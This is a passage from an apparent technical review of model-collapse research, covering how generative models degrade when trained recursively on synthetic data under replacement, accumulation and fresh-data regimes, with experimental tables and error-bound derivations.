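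The researchers measured quality by precision, the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of the real ones, and diversity by recall, the share of real pictures that fall within the range of the generated ones. A generator that produced the same realistic face a thousand times would have perfect precision but almost no recall.

A parameter $\lambda$ controlled how biased the sampling was. At $\lambda = 1$, the pictures were an unbiased sample from the model. Lower values favoured typical pictures, which usually look better. For a bell curve, $\lambda$ multiplies the variance, as temperature does. For StyleGAN2, $\lambda$ was the "truncation" setting. For the diffusion model, it was $1/(1+w)$, where $w$ is the strength of the guidance that pushes each picture towards its label.

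In a "fully synthetic loop", each model's output replaces the data used to train the one before it. With unbiased sampling, both precision and recall fell over five generations. Faint cross-hatching on the generated faces became more obvious with each generation. The generated digits were illegible by generation 10, and their ten original clusters had merged into one.

With biased sampling, precision rose and the digits stayed legible, but recall fell faster than with unbiased sampling. By generation 10, the digit generator produced essentially a single set of ten digits. The Fréchet inception distance from the real pictures got worse with either kind of sampling. Someone who judged the pictures individually would have thought the biased loop was working well.

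Alemohammad and colleagues attribute the decline under unbiased sampling to the finite size of each training set. That seems doubtful for the faces, because FFHQ has 70,000 photographs, and if the synthetic datasets were of similar size, a bell curve fitted to that many samples would hardly change in five generations. The cross-hatching suggests a systematic error in the network or its training, which each generation copied and then added to. Alemohammad and colleagues themselves suggest the pattern may be a fingerprint of the architecture.

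### Two readings of the faces result

The disputed graph comes from the synthetic augmentation loop. For the faces, Alemohammad and colleagues let the pool of synthetic pictures grow at a constant rate, so each model had access to the real photographs and the output of all earlier generations. The experiment therefore closely resembles accumulation.

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the Fréchet inception distance had doubled by the fifth model and then stopped rising. Precision and recall also fell, though more slowly than under replacement, and the cross-hatching reappeared in a milder form. Alemohammad and colleagues took this to mean that the decline was delayed, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it to mean that collapse was avoided.

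The graph covers only about six generations, which is too few to prove either claim. A score that rises by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on seems to level off but has no upper limit. One that rises by 1, then 1/4, then 1/9 and so on never passes 1.65. It would be hard to tell these curves apart from a handful of noisy measurements. The result does show that the real photographs slowed the damage but did not keep the generator at its original standard.

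*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, a later paper from Alemohammad and colleagues' group, classifies such a plateau as mitigation rather than prevention and puts Gerstgrasser and colleagues' work in the same category.

The same trade-off between quality and diversity appeared when the digit generator trained on both fixed real data and synthetic data. Biased sampling could raise precision but lowered recall, and the overall distance between the generated and real digits still grew. Only the loop with enough fresh human data at every generation kept both quality and diversity from declining.

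### Variety in written text

Perplexity doesn't show whether a model has begun to write the same few sentences. Guo, Shang and colleagues therefore measured the variety of the text directly in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023). They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a larger relative of OPT-125M, to summarize news articles, complete the abstracts of computational linguistics papers from a title and first sentence, and write stories from short prompts.

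The first model trained on human examples. Each of the next five trained only on its predecessor's answers to the original prompts, starting every time from a new copy of the pre-trained model. Guo and colleagues used several measures, of which the table gives three:

- The lexical score is the proportion of three-word sequences that are distinct. If a text contains 100 such sequences and 40 different ones, it scores 40%.
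- For the syntactic score, a program works out the grammatical structure of each sentence, and the score is the average difference between pairs of structures.
- For the semantic score, another program turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the average distance between pairs.

| Task | Measure (%) | Human text | Generation 1 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
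| News summaries | Lexical | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| | Syntactic | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| | Semantic | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Abstracts | Lexical | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| | Syntactic | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| | Semantic | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories | Lexical | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| | Syntactic | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| | Semantic | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Lexical variety fell in all three tasks. Syntactic variety fell by about half between generations 1 and 6 for summaries and stories, but for abstracts it rose to 4.94 in generation 3 before dropping back. The semantic scores hardly changed, and Guo and colleagues suggest that synthetic data affect form more than content. They also found that the sentences became less coherent. The semantic score doesn't reflect this, because a text that jumps between unrelated subjects can still score well.

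The abstracts show how a minor feature of the original writing can come to dominate a model's output. Papers in this field often link to their code or data. By generation 5, one abstract about a translation system consisted largely of invented web addresses and remarks on where to find the results.

Guo and colleagues conclude that diversity declined fastest in story writing, the most creative task. Their results only partly support this. Lexical variety in the stories fell by 32 points, but 26 of those points were lost between the human stories and the output of generation 1, which had trained only on human stories. That initial drop came from the limits of the model and the sampler, not from training on synthetic data. From generation 1 to generation 6, lexical variety fell by 13% for stories, 28% for summaries and 39% for abstracts.

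The tasks also had different sampler settings. For summaries, Guo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and considered only the most likely tokens that together made up 10% of the probability, which often leaves only one candidate. For stories, the temperature was 0.7 and the limit was 90%. Differences in results between the tasks may therefore come from the sampler settings as much as from how much creativity each task required.

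Guo and colleagues also tested two changes to the training data for stories. Variety declined more steeply when they discarded the 20% of synthetic stories that a program rated least acceptable as English. Adding new human stories in each generation helped only a little, although they describe these as making up about a fifth of the training set.

None of this was visible in the perplexity scores for stories, which fell from 14.1 to 2.7 over the six generations. Guo and colleagues used perplexity to measure how well each model fitted its training data, and synthetic text is easier to fit because it is more predictable. In the Wikipedia experiment perplexity rose, because Shumailov and colleagues measured it on human text. Anyone who monitors such a loop needs to know which text the score was measured on.

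### When answers become more correct

*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) used logical expressions such as "not (True and False)" because a computer can evaluate them, whereas it is hard to check automatically whether a story or an abstract is good. The original dataset had 10,000 different expressions, all true. In each of 50 generations, the researchers trained a model with 10.6 million parameters from scratch and sampled from it at a temperature of 0.8.

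About 20% of the first model's expressions were not true. When each model's output replaced the previous training data, the errors disappeared by generation 6. But the expressions also became less varied, which Briesch and colleagues measured by the average number of changes needed to turn one expression into another, adjusted for length. By generation 39, the model produced only one expression.

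The number of different expressions stayed stable for about ten generations, while the average difference between them was already falling steeply. The number then dropped to around 400 by generation 15 and below 10 by generation 21. A simple count would therefore have revealed the problem late, because the model had begun to favour similar expressions long before it stopped producing the others.

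Another test by Briesch and colleagues gives a reason to doubt their suggestion that retraining might help with correctness. When they started with expressions that were all false, the share of false expressions dipped by about 20% and then rose to 100%. Repeated training had reinforced whichever kind of expression was in the majority, true or false.

They also started with equal numbers of true and false expressions and ran the loop five times, for 10 generations each. Two runs moved towards all true, one quickly and one slowly. Another moved quickly to all false, and the other two stayed balanced. This looks very much like drift, in which chance determines which type takes over, although the low temperature probably sped it up. A loop like this will raise accuracy if most of the data are correct at the start, and lower it if most are wrong.

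Variety also declined when older data stayed in the training set, but more slowly. It fell by 30% over 50 generations when the original data and every earlier model contributed equally to a dataset of fixed size. Variety fell by 22% when the dataset grew and a tenth of each addition was new real data. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

### Who is in the tail?

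In a dataset about people, the tail may be members of a minority group. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, tested what happens to such groups when image generators train in sequence and classifiers then train on the generated images. In one setting, each classifier also trained on labels from the previous classifier, so errors could build up in both the images and the labels.

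Wyllie and colleagues used coloured versions of two sets of digit images, in which colour stood for group membership, and two sets of face photographs, CelebA and FairFace. The digit experiments ran for 40 generations and the face experiments for 5 to 10. To track the groups, they generated 1,000 images per generation and labelled them with classifiers trained on the original data.

In CelebA, where the groups were defined by gender, the minority group's share of the generated faces eventually fell to 0%. The classifiers were predicting whether a face had been rated as attractive, and their accuracy also dropped by 15%. Wyllie and colleagues chose this task partly because its errors and disparities are well documented.

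Minorities did not disappear in every dataset. In one set of coloured digits, the images came to look like an 8, or like all the digits laid on top of each other, but the balance of the groups changed little. The FairFace images deteriorated badly but kept their balance of groups and classes. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which features will survive. The counts for late generations may be less reliable, because the classifiers that assigned people to groups had learned from clear photographs but were labelling badly degraded ones.

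Average accuracy on the original data fell along with fairness, but the harm to minorities was hidden when Wyllie and colleagues scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels. Accuracy on this test was close to 100% in the experiments where only the labels were passed on, and the groups appeared to receive almost equal treatment. A classifier that repeats its predecessor's mistakes agrees with it, so a developer who no longer had any original labels could mistake this agreement for success.

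Using real data for half of each training set slowed the decline considerably. Wyllie and colleagues also chose each training batch to represent every combination of group and class as equally as the available samples allowed. This reduced the disparities in most of the datasets when the classifiers were trained in sequence. It did not help with FairFace, because the original generator had produced too few faces from most of the racial groups.

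### Small models under replacement

These experiments differ in ways that make it hard to estimate a general rate of collapse. The table covers the main runs under replacement.

| Experiment | Model | Sampling | Human input after generation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | OPT-125M, fine-tuned | Beam search | Prompts and validation text |
| Guo and colleagues | OPT-350M, fine-tuned | Low temperature, likely tokens only | Prompts |
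| Briesch and colleagues | 10.6 million parameters, from scratch | Temperature 0.8 | None |
| Alemohammad and colleagues | StyleGAN2 and a diffusion model, from scratch | Unbiased and biased | None |

In their main runs, all three language experiments used samplers that favour likely words. This is realistic, but it means the experiments don't show how fast variety would fall without that bias. Alemohammad and colleagues compared biased and unbiased sampling for images, and found that the bias changed both the speed and the kind of damage.

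The two OPT experiments also continued to rely on human data, because they replaced only the fine-tuning data. Both started with a model already trained on a large amount of human text, and both kept using human prompts. The decline might have been faster if each generation had started with random parameters and produced its text without prompts.

It is also unclear how model size affects collapse, and none of the experiments in the table varied only the size of the model. The largest model in the OPT family has 175 billion parameters, 1,400 times as many as OPT-125M. Shumailov and colleagues say they could easily reproduce their results with larger models trained from scratch, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions. Briesch and colleagues did train from scratch, but with a tiny model and a vocabulary of eight tokens, and they warn that models with billions of parameters may behave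 differently. A larger model might represent rare cases better, but it might also copy the quirks of synthetic data more closely. Xie and Hu report in their review that larger models are more prone to amplify collapse.

Some later work under replacement still used small models. In 2025, Benati and colleagues trained a network with only 30 states to predict, and in 2026 Gilestro reduced an image generator that drew handwritten digits to one kind of picture. Such models take little compute, so researchers can run them for many generations to study how a loss happens. But the number of generations it takes can't be applied to a commercial language model, which differs in its data, sampler and size.

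Experiments that replace the old data with a model's output test a worst case, as Alemohammad and colleagues acknowledge, which limits what one can infer from them. A failure in these experiments shows that a model's output is not a full substitute for the data it learned from. Finding out how much of the damage comes from discarding the old data requires training the same models with and without that data, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues did with TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories.

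## Does keeping the original human data prevent collapse?

Keeping the original data usually stops the average error from growing without limit, but it doesn't guarantee that later models are as good as the first. Experiments mostly support this, and proofs exist for a broad class of statistical models. These proofs apply when errors are random and partly cancel out. If every generation repeats the same mistake, the damage can keep growing even with the human data in the training set, though usually much more slowly than when synthetic data replaces it.

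### Training with and without the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained series of language models from scratch on TinyStories, using a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and 125 million. In each generation, a new model was trained for one pass over its data and then generated a synthetic dataset as large as TinyStories (470 million tokens). They ran this loop under both replacement and accumulation.

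The table shows the test loss. The sampling temperature was 1 except where stated.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| GPT-2, 9 million, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 125 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

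Every model got worse under replacement and slightly better under accumulation. Replacement did far more damage at the low temperature. By generation 10, GPT-2's loss had reached 9.85, which raised its perplexity from about 6 to about 19,000. At a temperature of 1, its perplexity rose only to about 18.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues controlled for quantity by training GPT-2 on purely synthetic datasets that grew as fast as the accumulated ones. Its loss at generation 4 was 2.18, better than the 2.39 under ordinary replacement but much worse than the 1.74 under accumulation. About a third of the gap between replacement and accumulation came from the amount of data, and the rest came from keeping the old data. The researchers also varied how long the first model trained, to test whether a poor first batch of stories explained the result, and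 the pattern stayed the same.

The fall in loss under accumulation is not good evidence that the models learned anything new from the synthetic stories, because a model that has seen its data only once can still improve by training on the same data again. When GPT-2 trained on a fifth of TinyStories, its loss was 2.56 after one pass and 1.99 after three. Accumulation reduced it less, to 2.28 by generation 4, when the model made one pass through four times as much text.

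The "real" data in this experiment were also synthetic, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. This doesn't affect the comparison between the regimes, since the original stories are still the source that later models should match. But the stories are written at a kindergarten level, so they probably contain far fewer rare words and subjects than the web does.

The results for molecules were similar. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, on 40,000 examples from a dataset of drugs. Over eight generations, test loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Under replacement, it rose mostly in the first generation trained on synthetic data and only a little in later generations.

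The exception was an experiment on faces, in which the researchers trained variational autoencoders on the CelebA dataset. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild the picture from that list. It generates new faces from random lists. Under replacement, the models ended up producing a single type of face. Under accumulation, the test loss still rose, but much more slowly. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but minor ones such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

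Given a real photograph of someone wearing glasses, a later autoencoder trained on accumulated data could still rebuild the picture accurately. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that details like glasses had come to occupy a smaller part of the space of possible lists, so a random list rarely produced them. Only pictures generated from random lists, not rebuilt photographs, are added to the next dataset. If no generated face has glasses, the original photographs become the only source of examples.

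Kazdan and colleagues extended the comparison to much larger language models. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, a collection of instructions and answers. Over ten generations, the loss on real data rose under replacement but stayed stable under accumulation. The difference is therefore unlikely to be limited to tiny models, although fine-tuning leaves in place most of what a model learned from human text.

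### Why the error stays bounded

Linear regression shows how the old data hold the error down. Gerstgrasser and colleagues adapted a model by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, who had worked out the case of replacement. Each example has $d$ input numbers, $x$, and a label

$$y = x\cdot w^* + \varepsilon,$$

where $w^*$ contains the true weights and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates the weights from $T$ examples by least squares. (Here, $T$ is a number of examples, not a temperature.) It then gives the same inputs new labels, using its estimated weights and fresh noise, and the next model learns from those labels.

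Let $X$ be the table of inputs and $E_i$ the noise in the $i$-th batch of labels. If a model trained on that batch alone, the noise would shift its weights by

$$u_i = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top E_i.$$

For independent inputs with a standard normal distribution, the expected squared size of this shift is

$$e_1 = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}.$$

This is also the first model's test error, if one leaves out the noise that no model could predict.

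Under replacement, each model starts from its predecessor's weights and adds a new shift, so $\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + u_n$. The shifts are independent and average zero, so their expected squares add up. The error at generation $n$ is therefore $n\,e_1$, which grows without limit.

Under accumulation, the data at generation $n$ consist of $n$ equal batches with the same inputs. The least-squares fit to all of them is the average of the fits to each one. The first $n-1$ batches have an average fit of $\hat w_{n-1}$, by definition, and the newest batch alone would give $\hat w_{n-1}+u_n$. The new weights are therefore

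$$\hat w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1} + (\hat w_{n-1}+u_n)}{n} = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{u_n}{n}.$$

The new shift has only $1/n$ of its former size, so its expected square is $e_1/n^2$. Adding up all the generations gives

$$e_1\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,e_1 \approx 1.645\,e_1.$$

However long the loop runs, the error never exceeds the first model's error by more than about 64%.

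If $d = 10$, $T = 111$ and $\sigma = 1$, the first error is $10/(111-10-1) = 0.1$. The table also includes the control from the language experiment, a purely synthetic dataset that grows as fast as the accumulated one.

| Generation | Replacement | Growing synthetic dataset | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 |
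| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 |
| Limit | None | None | 0.164 |

The unpredictable noise adds 1 to each of these figures. The total squared error therefore rises from 1.10 to at most 1.16 under accumulation, an increase that a user might never notice, but reaches 11 after 100 generations of replacement.

With a growing synthetic dataset, the error grows much more slowly than under ordinary replacement, but it still has no upper limit. At generation $i$, the model has $i$ times as many examples as the first, so averaging reduces the new error to $e_1/i$. But all the examples come from the previous model, so the new model keeps all of that model's error and adds its own. The total is $e_1(1+1/2+1/3+\dots+1/n)$, which grows like the logarithm of $n$. In the example, each doubling of the number of generations adds about 0.07. Under accumulation, the older batches pull the weights back towards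 earlier, better estimates, which changes $1/i$ to $1/i^2$.

A purely synthetic dataset can also keep the error finite if its size grows faster than linearly over the generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proves that the summed error converges if the sample size at generation $t$ grows as $t^{1+s}$, for any $s$ above zero. In the regression example, the error would have the same limit as under accumulation if the datasets grew as $t^2$, but the tenth model would need 100 times as much data as the first.

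The regression results put the three regimes in the same order as the GPT-2 experiment did. However, the formula predicts a small deterioration under accumulation, so it doesn't explain why GPT-2 improved. GPT-2 probably improved because a language model that has seen each story only once still has more to learn, while least squares finds the best fit to the data in one step.

### How general is the result?

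Linear regression is a very simple case, and the models in this setting only relabel existing inputs, while a language model generates whole texts. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, showed that the same factor applies to a large family of models, including many standard distributions, such as the normal, binomial and Poisson, and methods such as logistic regression.

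Their argument concerns very large samples, where each estimate is so close to the truth that the likelihood is approximately quadratic nearby. Small errors then combine as they do in linear regression, whatever the model looks like elsewhere. The proof requires a smooth loss and inputs from a known distribution that doesn't change between generations. Dey and Donoho point out that the top layer of most modern networks has the required form. The proof doesn't cover the layers below it, which learn how to represent the data.

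Equivalently, under accumulation, a model at any generation is at least as accurate as one trained on $6/\pi^2$, or about 61%, of the original number of real examples. With 10,000 originals, that is about 6,080. Under replacement, the model is only as accurate as one trained on 1,000 real examples by generation 10, and 100 by generation 100.

Dey and Donoho tested logistic regression on four small datasets, including one of Titanic passengers, for 50 generations. The loss barely rose under accumulation. They also classified the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, using features from networks already trained on other images. The loss then kept rising under accumulation, though more slowly than under replacement. They had stopped the training early to save computing time, so the models did not fully satisfy the proof's assumptions.

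The proof also fixes the number of generations before letting the sample size go to infinity. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, observe that the human share of the data therefore never approaches zero, which is the case that worries people most. They prove a result that does cover it. Suppose that each generation adds $M$ samples and that the model has $d$ parameters, $\theta$, with true values $\theta^*$. If

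$$M \ge c\,(\ln n+1)^2\,\ln^2\!\left(\frac{7dn}{\delta}\right),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the model after $n$ generations satisfies

$$\lVert\theta_n-\theta^*\rVert \le C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4d/\delta)}{M}}.$$

The second formula doesn't contain $n$. As long as the samples meet a requirement that grows very slowly with the number of generations, the error stays within the same limit even as the share of human data goes to zero. The constants $c$ and $C$ depend on how smooth the model is, so the guarantee may be weak in practice.

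The theorem has several conditions. Different parameters must give different distributions, and the set of possible outputs must be the same for all of them. The log-probabilities must change smoothly with the parameters, and the data must carry enough information about every parameter to determine its value. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately. The condition about information looks doubtful for very large networks, because many changes to their parameters barely affect the output.

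Without such conditions, accumulation can fail in the very next generation. Barzilai and Shamir construct an example in which the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each model in the family has a setting, $\alpha$, and the model with $\alpha = 0$ reproduces the real distribution exactly. Every other model puts a small probability, $\alpha/2$, on values between 2 and 3. Half of that probability goes into a narrow spike, which can be anywhere in that interval and narrows extremely fast as $\alpha$ increases.

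With $M$ real samples, the first model typically has an $\alpha$ of about $1/(2M)$ and is an excellent fit. But when it generates $M$ new samples, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one falls between 2 and 3. The second model then fits best with its spike on that stray value, because a narrow spike gives the value an enormous likelihood. This requires a large $\alpha$, which moves a substantial part of the probability away from the real distribution. The real samples still make up half of the second model's training data, but they can't outweigh the stray value.

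In this example, the family of models has to change with the sample size. Barzilai and Shamir also construct a single family that collapses at every sample size, after a number of generations that can grow as slowly as $\ln\ln M$. In both cases, a model trained only on real data would approach the truth as the data grew. Barzilai and Shamir call the examples artificial and doubt that a smooth model could fail this way, but they use them to show that a good learning method and a full archive do not by themselves prevent collapse. This qualifies the broader claims by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, by Dey and Donoho, and by Schaeffer and colleagues in *Position*.

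### Mistakes that don't average out

The bound of $\pi^2/6$ depends on random errors with an average of zero. Suppose instead that every model shifts its output by the same amount, $b$, relative to its training data. Under replacement, the shift after $n$ generations is $nb$. Under accumulation, it is

$$b\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right),$$

which has no upper limit. After 100 generations it is about $5b$, compared with $100b$ under replacement. Accumulation slows this kind of damage greatly but doesn't stop it.

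Kazdan and colleagues found a case in which accumulating data slows collapse but does not prevent it, using kernel density estimation, a method that places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps together. To generate a sample, the method picks a data point at random and adds noise. If the bumps have a fixed width, $h$, the noise always increases the variance by $h^2$. With an original variance of 1 and $h = 0.5$, the variance reaches 26 after 100 generations of replacement. Under accumulation it reaches only 2.3, but it keeps growing. Kazdan and colleagues prove that the test loss eventually diverges under both replacement and accumulation.

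They also prove that narrowing the bumps as the dataset grows prevents this under accumulation. Statisticians normally make the width of the bumps proportional to the dataset's size to the power $-1/5$. The variance added at generation $i$ then shrinks as $1/i^{7/5}$, so the total added variance is finite. In some of their tests on artificial datasets, accumulation lowered the loss, because the synthetic points filled gaps between the real ones.

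Low-temperature sampling is another repeated bias. At a temperature of 0.9, a bell curve loses 99% of its variance in 44 rounds of replacement. If each round instead adds an equal-sized batch to the pool and each model fits the whole pool, about 71% of the variance is left after 44 rounds, and getting down to 1% would take about $10^{20}$ rounds. The variance still goes to zero in theory, which counts as collapse under one of the eight definitions, but no developer would run enough rounds to see it.

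A repeated bias could also explain why the autoencoders and the CIFAR-10 classifiers kept getting slowly worse. Neither experiment measured bias separately, though.

### Training on part of the pool

Kazdan and colleagues also tested subsampling, because computing budgets might not keep pace with the data. They used five settings: bell curves, kernel density estimation, linear regression, fine-tuning Gemma 2, and training on TinyStories. The test loss usually levelled off, and it was always higher than under accumulation and lower than under replacement.

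Dey and Donoho simulated the same regime for estimating the centre of a bell curve. After 100 generations the error seemed to have settled, but they could not tell whether it had converged or was still growing very slowly. For large samples, a short calculation suggests that it converges. Take the first model's error as 1. The batch that brings the pool to $k$ batches carries its own sampling noise, of size 1, and the noise from the previous model's random selection, of size $1-1/(k-1)$. Both affect the pool's average only through that one batch, so their contribution is divided by $k^2$. The latest model's own selection adds up to 1 more. The limit is

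$$1+\sum_{k=2}^{\infty}\frac{2-\frac1{k-1}}{k^2}+1 = \frac{\pi^2}{2}-2 \approx 2.93.$$

A fixed budget therefore leaves the model with nearly three times its original error, compared with 1.645 times under full accumulation and 100 times after 100 generations of replacement. This bound, like the others, covers only random errors.

### Does a bounded average protect the tail?

Critics of the claim that accumulation avoids collapse can accept every proof above. A limit on the average error allows some lasting damage and does little to rule out the loss of rare cases, such as the missing glasses.

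Accumulation does protect the tail against sampling noise, because the original items stay in the pool even when a later sample misses them. Suppose one customer in the café's first record ordered a drink that nobody else did. By the time the pool contains ten batches, there is about a 94% chance that the models have reproduced the drink at least once. Hot chocolate would typically settle between 0.6% and 1.4% of orders, not far from its true share of 1%.

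Kazdan and colleagues prove something similar for bell curves. With $M$ samples per generation, the expected variance under accumulation converges to

$$\sigma_0^2\,\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt M)}{\pi/\sqrt M}.$$

With 100 samples this is 98.4% of the original variance, and with 10 samples it is 84%. The tail shrinks proportionally more than the variance. If the mean stays the same, the share of cases more than three original standard deviations from it drops from 0.27% to 0.25% with 100 samples and to 0.11% with 10.

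This defence fails if the models or their samplers leave rare items out. Suppose the café's sampler discards every drink with a probability below 2%. No synthetic batch will contain hot chocolate, so the only hot chocolates in the pool will be the 10 in the original record. At generation 10, they make up 10 of 10,000 orders, or 0.1%. A model that copies these frequencies has an average test loss of 0.724, compared with 0.710 for a perfect model. The average loss is only 2% higher, but the loss on hot chocolate has risen from 4.6 to 6.9, and it will rise by another 2.3 each time the number of generations increases tenfold.

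The language results can't rule out this kind of damage, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported the average loss and some sample stories, neither of which would reveal a gradual loss of unusual words. By "avoiding" collapse they mean that the error stays bounded, and they list the loss of modes and the amplification of artifacts as separate problems for future work. The objection therefore doesn't refute their result, but it is a reason not to infer from that result that synthetic data are harmless. The review in *Context Collapse* similarly says that careful accumulation can avert catastrophe but that synthetic data still cause problems for scaling. *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) derives such problems from very small shares of synthetic data.

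### Does the web accumulate data?

Replacement describes the web poorly, because people don't delete existing books, articles and pictures each time a company releases a model. Kazdan and colleagues quote the technology investor Guido Appenzeller, who points out that AI output won't replace the *Mona Lisa* and that the classics will remain in the training data. Replacement is more plausible in narrower settings, such as when a company repeatedly fine-tunes a model on the model's own latest output.

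Accumulating data is more realistic than replacing it, but the basic version makes its own assumptions. Each generation adds a synthetic batch as large as the original human dataset, and every item carries the same weight. Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe their setting as in some sense maximally pessimistic, because synthetic data are added to the internet without control or filtering. In one respect the setting is quite optimistic, because the amount of synthetic data added per generation never increases.

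If each synthetic batch is instead twice as large as all the earlier data combined, the human share falls to a third, then a ninth, and is about 0.005% by generation 10. Random errors are no worse than before, because such large batches contain little sampling noise. In a simple model that estimates an average, the total error stays below 1.34 times the first model's error. But repeated biases build up almost as fast as under replacement, because two thirds of every training set comes from the latest model. At a temperature of 0.9, a bell curve would keep only about 5% of its variance after 44 rounds, compared with 71% when the batches are equal.

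This may help explain a result that seems to contradict the others. In an early image experiment by Martínez and colleagues, models deteriorated quickly even though earlier data was kept. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, this happened only when each new batch was twice as large as all the existing data. Sampling noise would not cause such a decline, but a systematic error in the image generator could.

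The falling human share itself therefore matters less than what fills the rest of the pool. Kazdan and colleagues tested whether the number or the proportion of human examples matters more by fine-tuning the smallest Gemma 2 model on different mixtures of human and synthetic data. Both mattered. The number alone explained 59% of the variation in test loss, and the proportion alone explained 34%. When there were 1,024 human examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones improved the model. With more human examples, adding synthetic ones almost always made it worse. In some cases, removing all the synthetic data helped more than doubling the human data. The experiment covered only one round of training, but it shows that the data developers add still affects the model even when they keep every human example.

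Developers also filter their data heavily, which the accumulation experiments leave out. People continue to write, and new human data can correct a shared bias as well as dilute it. In the scenario Kazdan and colleagues consider most realistic, synthetic data from many models accumulate alongside a steady supply of new human data. They think collapse is unlikely under those conditions.

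## How much fresh human data is enough?

The share of fresh human data needed differs between training loops. In the simplest models, any steady supply of new human data stops the error from growing without limit, and even one real example per generation can keep a model from settling on a single output. But the later models may still be far worse than one trained on clean data, especially if every generator repeats the same mistake. Some published results seem to contradict each other only because the studies measure models against different standards.

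### A mean estimated from mixed data

The basic trade-off appears in a model with one parameter, the mean of a quantity with known variance $\sigma^2$. Each generation estimates the mean from $M$ points. A share $a$ of them are new measurements from the real source, and the rest are samples from the previous model. The developer discards all earlier data.

The previous model's error reaches the new estimate only through the synthetic points, so it shrinks by a factor of $1-a$. The $M$ points also bring sampling noise of their own, with variance $\sigma^2/M$. If $e_n$ is the expected squared error at generation $n$, then

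$$e_n = (1-a)^2\,e_{n-1} + \frac{\sigma^2}{M}, \qquad e_\infty = \frac{\sigma^2/M}{1-(1-a)^2}.$$

Suppose the first model is trained on $M$ real points, which gives it an error of $\sigma^2/M$, and 10% of the points in each later generation are fresh. The error rises to 4.6 times its initial value by generation 10 and 5.2 times by generation 20, then settles at about 5.3 times. The table gives the long-run error for several shares of fresh data, in multiples of $\sigma^2/M$.

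| Fresh share | Mixed data | $M$ clean points | The fresh points alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3 | 1 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.01 | 1 | 1.11 |

Whether the 10% loop has collapsed depends on which column it is compared with. Its error is more than five times that of a clean dataset of the same size, but only about half that of the real tenth used alone. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, use the first comparison: a model has collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, instead check whether the long-run error goes to zero as the datasets get larger. The loop's error does, because it is proportional to $1/M$, so by that criterion the loop has not collapsed.

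The synthetic points help in this example because the previous model summarizes real measurements the developer threw away. Keeping those measurements would help more. Real points from just two generations, with no synthetic data, would give an error of 5.0, slightly lower than 5.3.

### The same human data every time

One of the earliest guarantees for training on mixed human and synthetic data applies when the human dataset is fixed. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) studied a loop in which each generation starts from the previous model's parameters and trains on the same real examples, plus $\lambda$ times as many synthetic ones from that model.

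They first assume unlimited data, so that there is no sampling noise. Let $\theta^*$ be the best model that the chosen family contains. If the first model is close enough to $\theta^*$ and

$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\kappa}\right) < \frac12,$$

then the later models return to $\theta^*$. Here, $\varepsilon$ is the Wasserstein distance between the best model and the real distribution, and $\kappa$ measures how sharply the likelihood peaks at $\theta^*$. $L$ limits how much the curvature of the log-likelihood can differ between nearby data points. A second theorem covers finite datasets, for which the models stay near $\theta^*$ with high probability.

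Since the expression in brackets is at least 1, $\lambda$ must be below one half, which means that more than two thirds of the training data must be real. But this condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the theorem doesn't imply that a loop fails when the real share is lower. Bertrand and colleagues retrained an image generator on equal amounts of real and synthetic faces and got pictures about as good as those from retraining on real faces only. In the mean example, an earlier error shrinks by a factor of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ per generation, which is below 1 for any finite $\lambda$.

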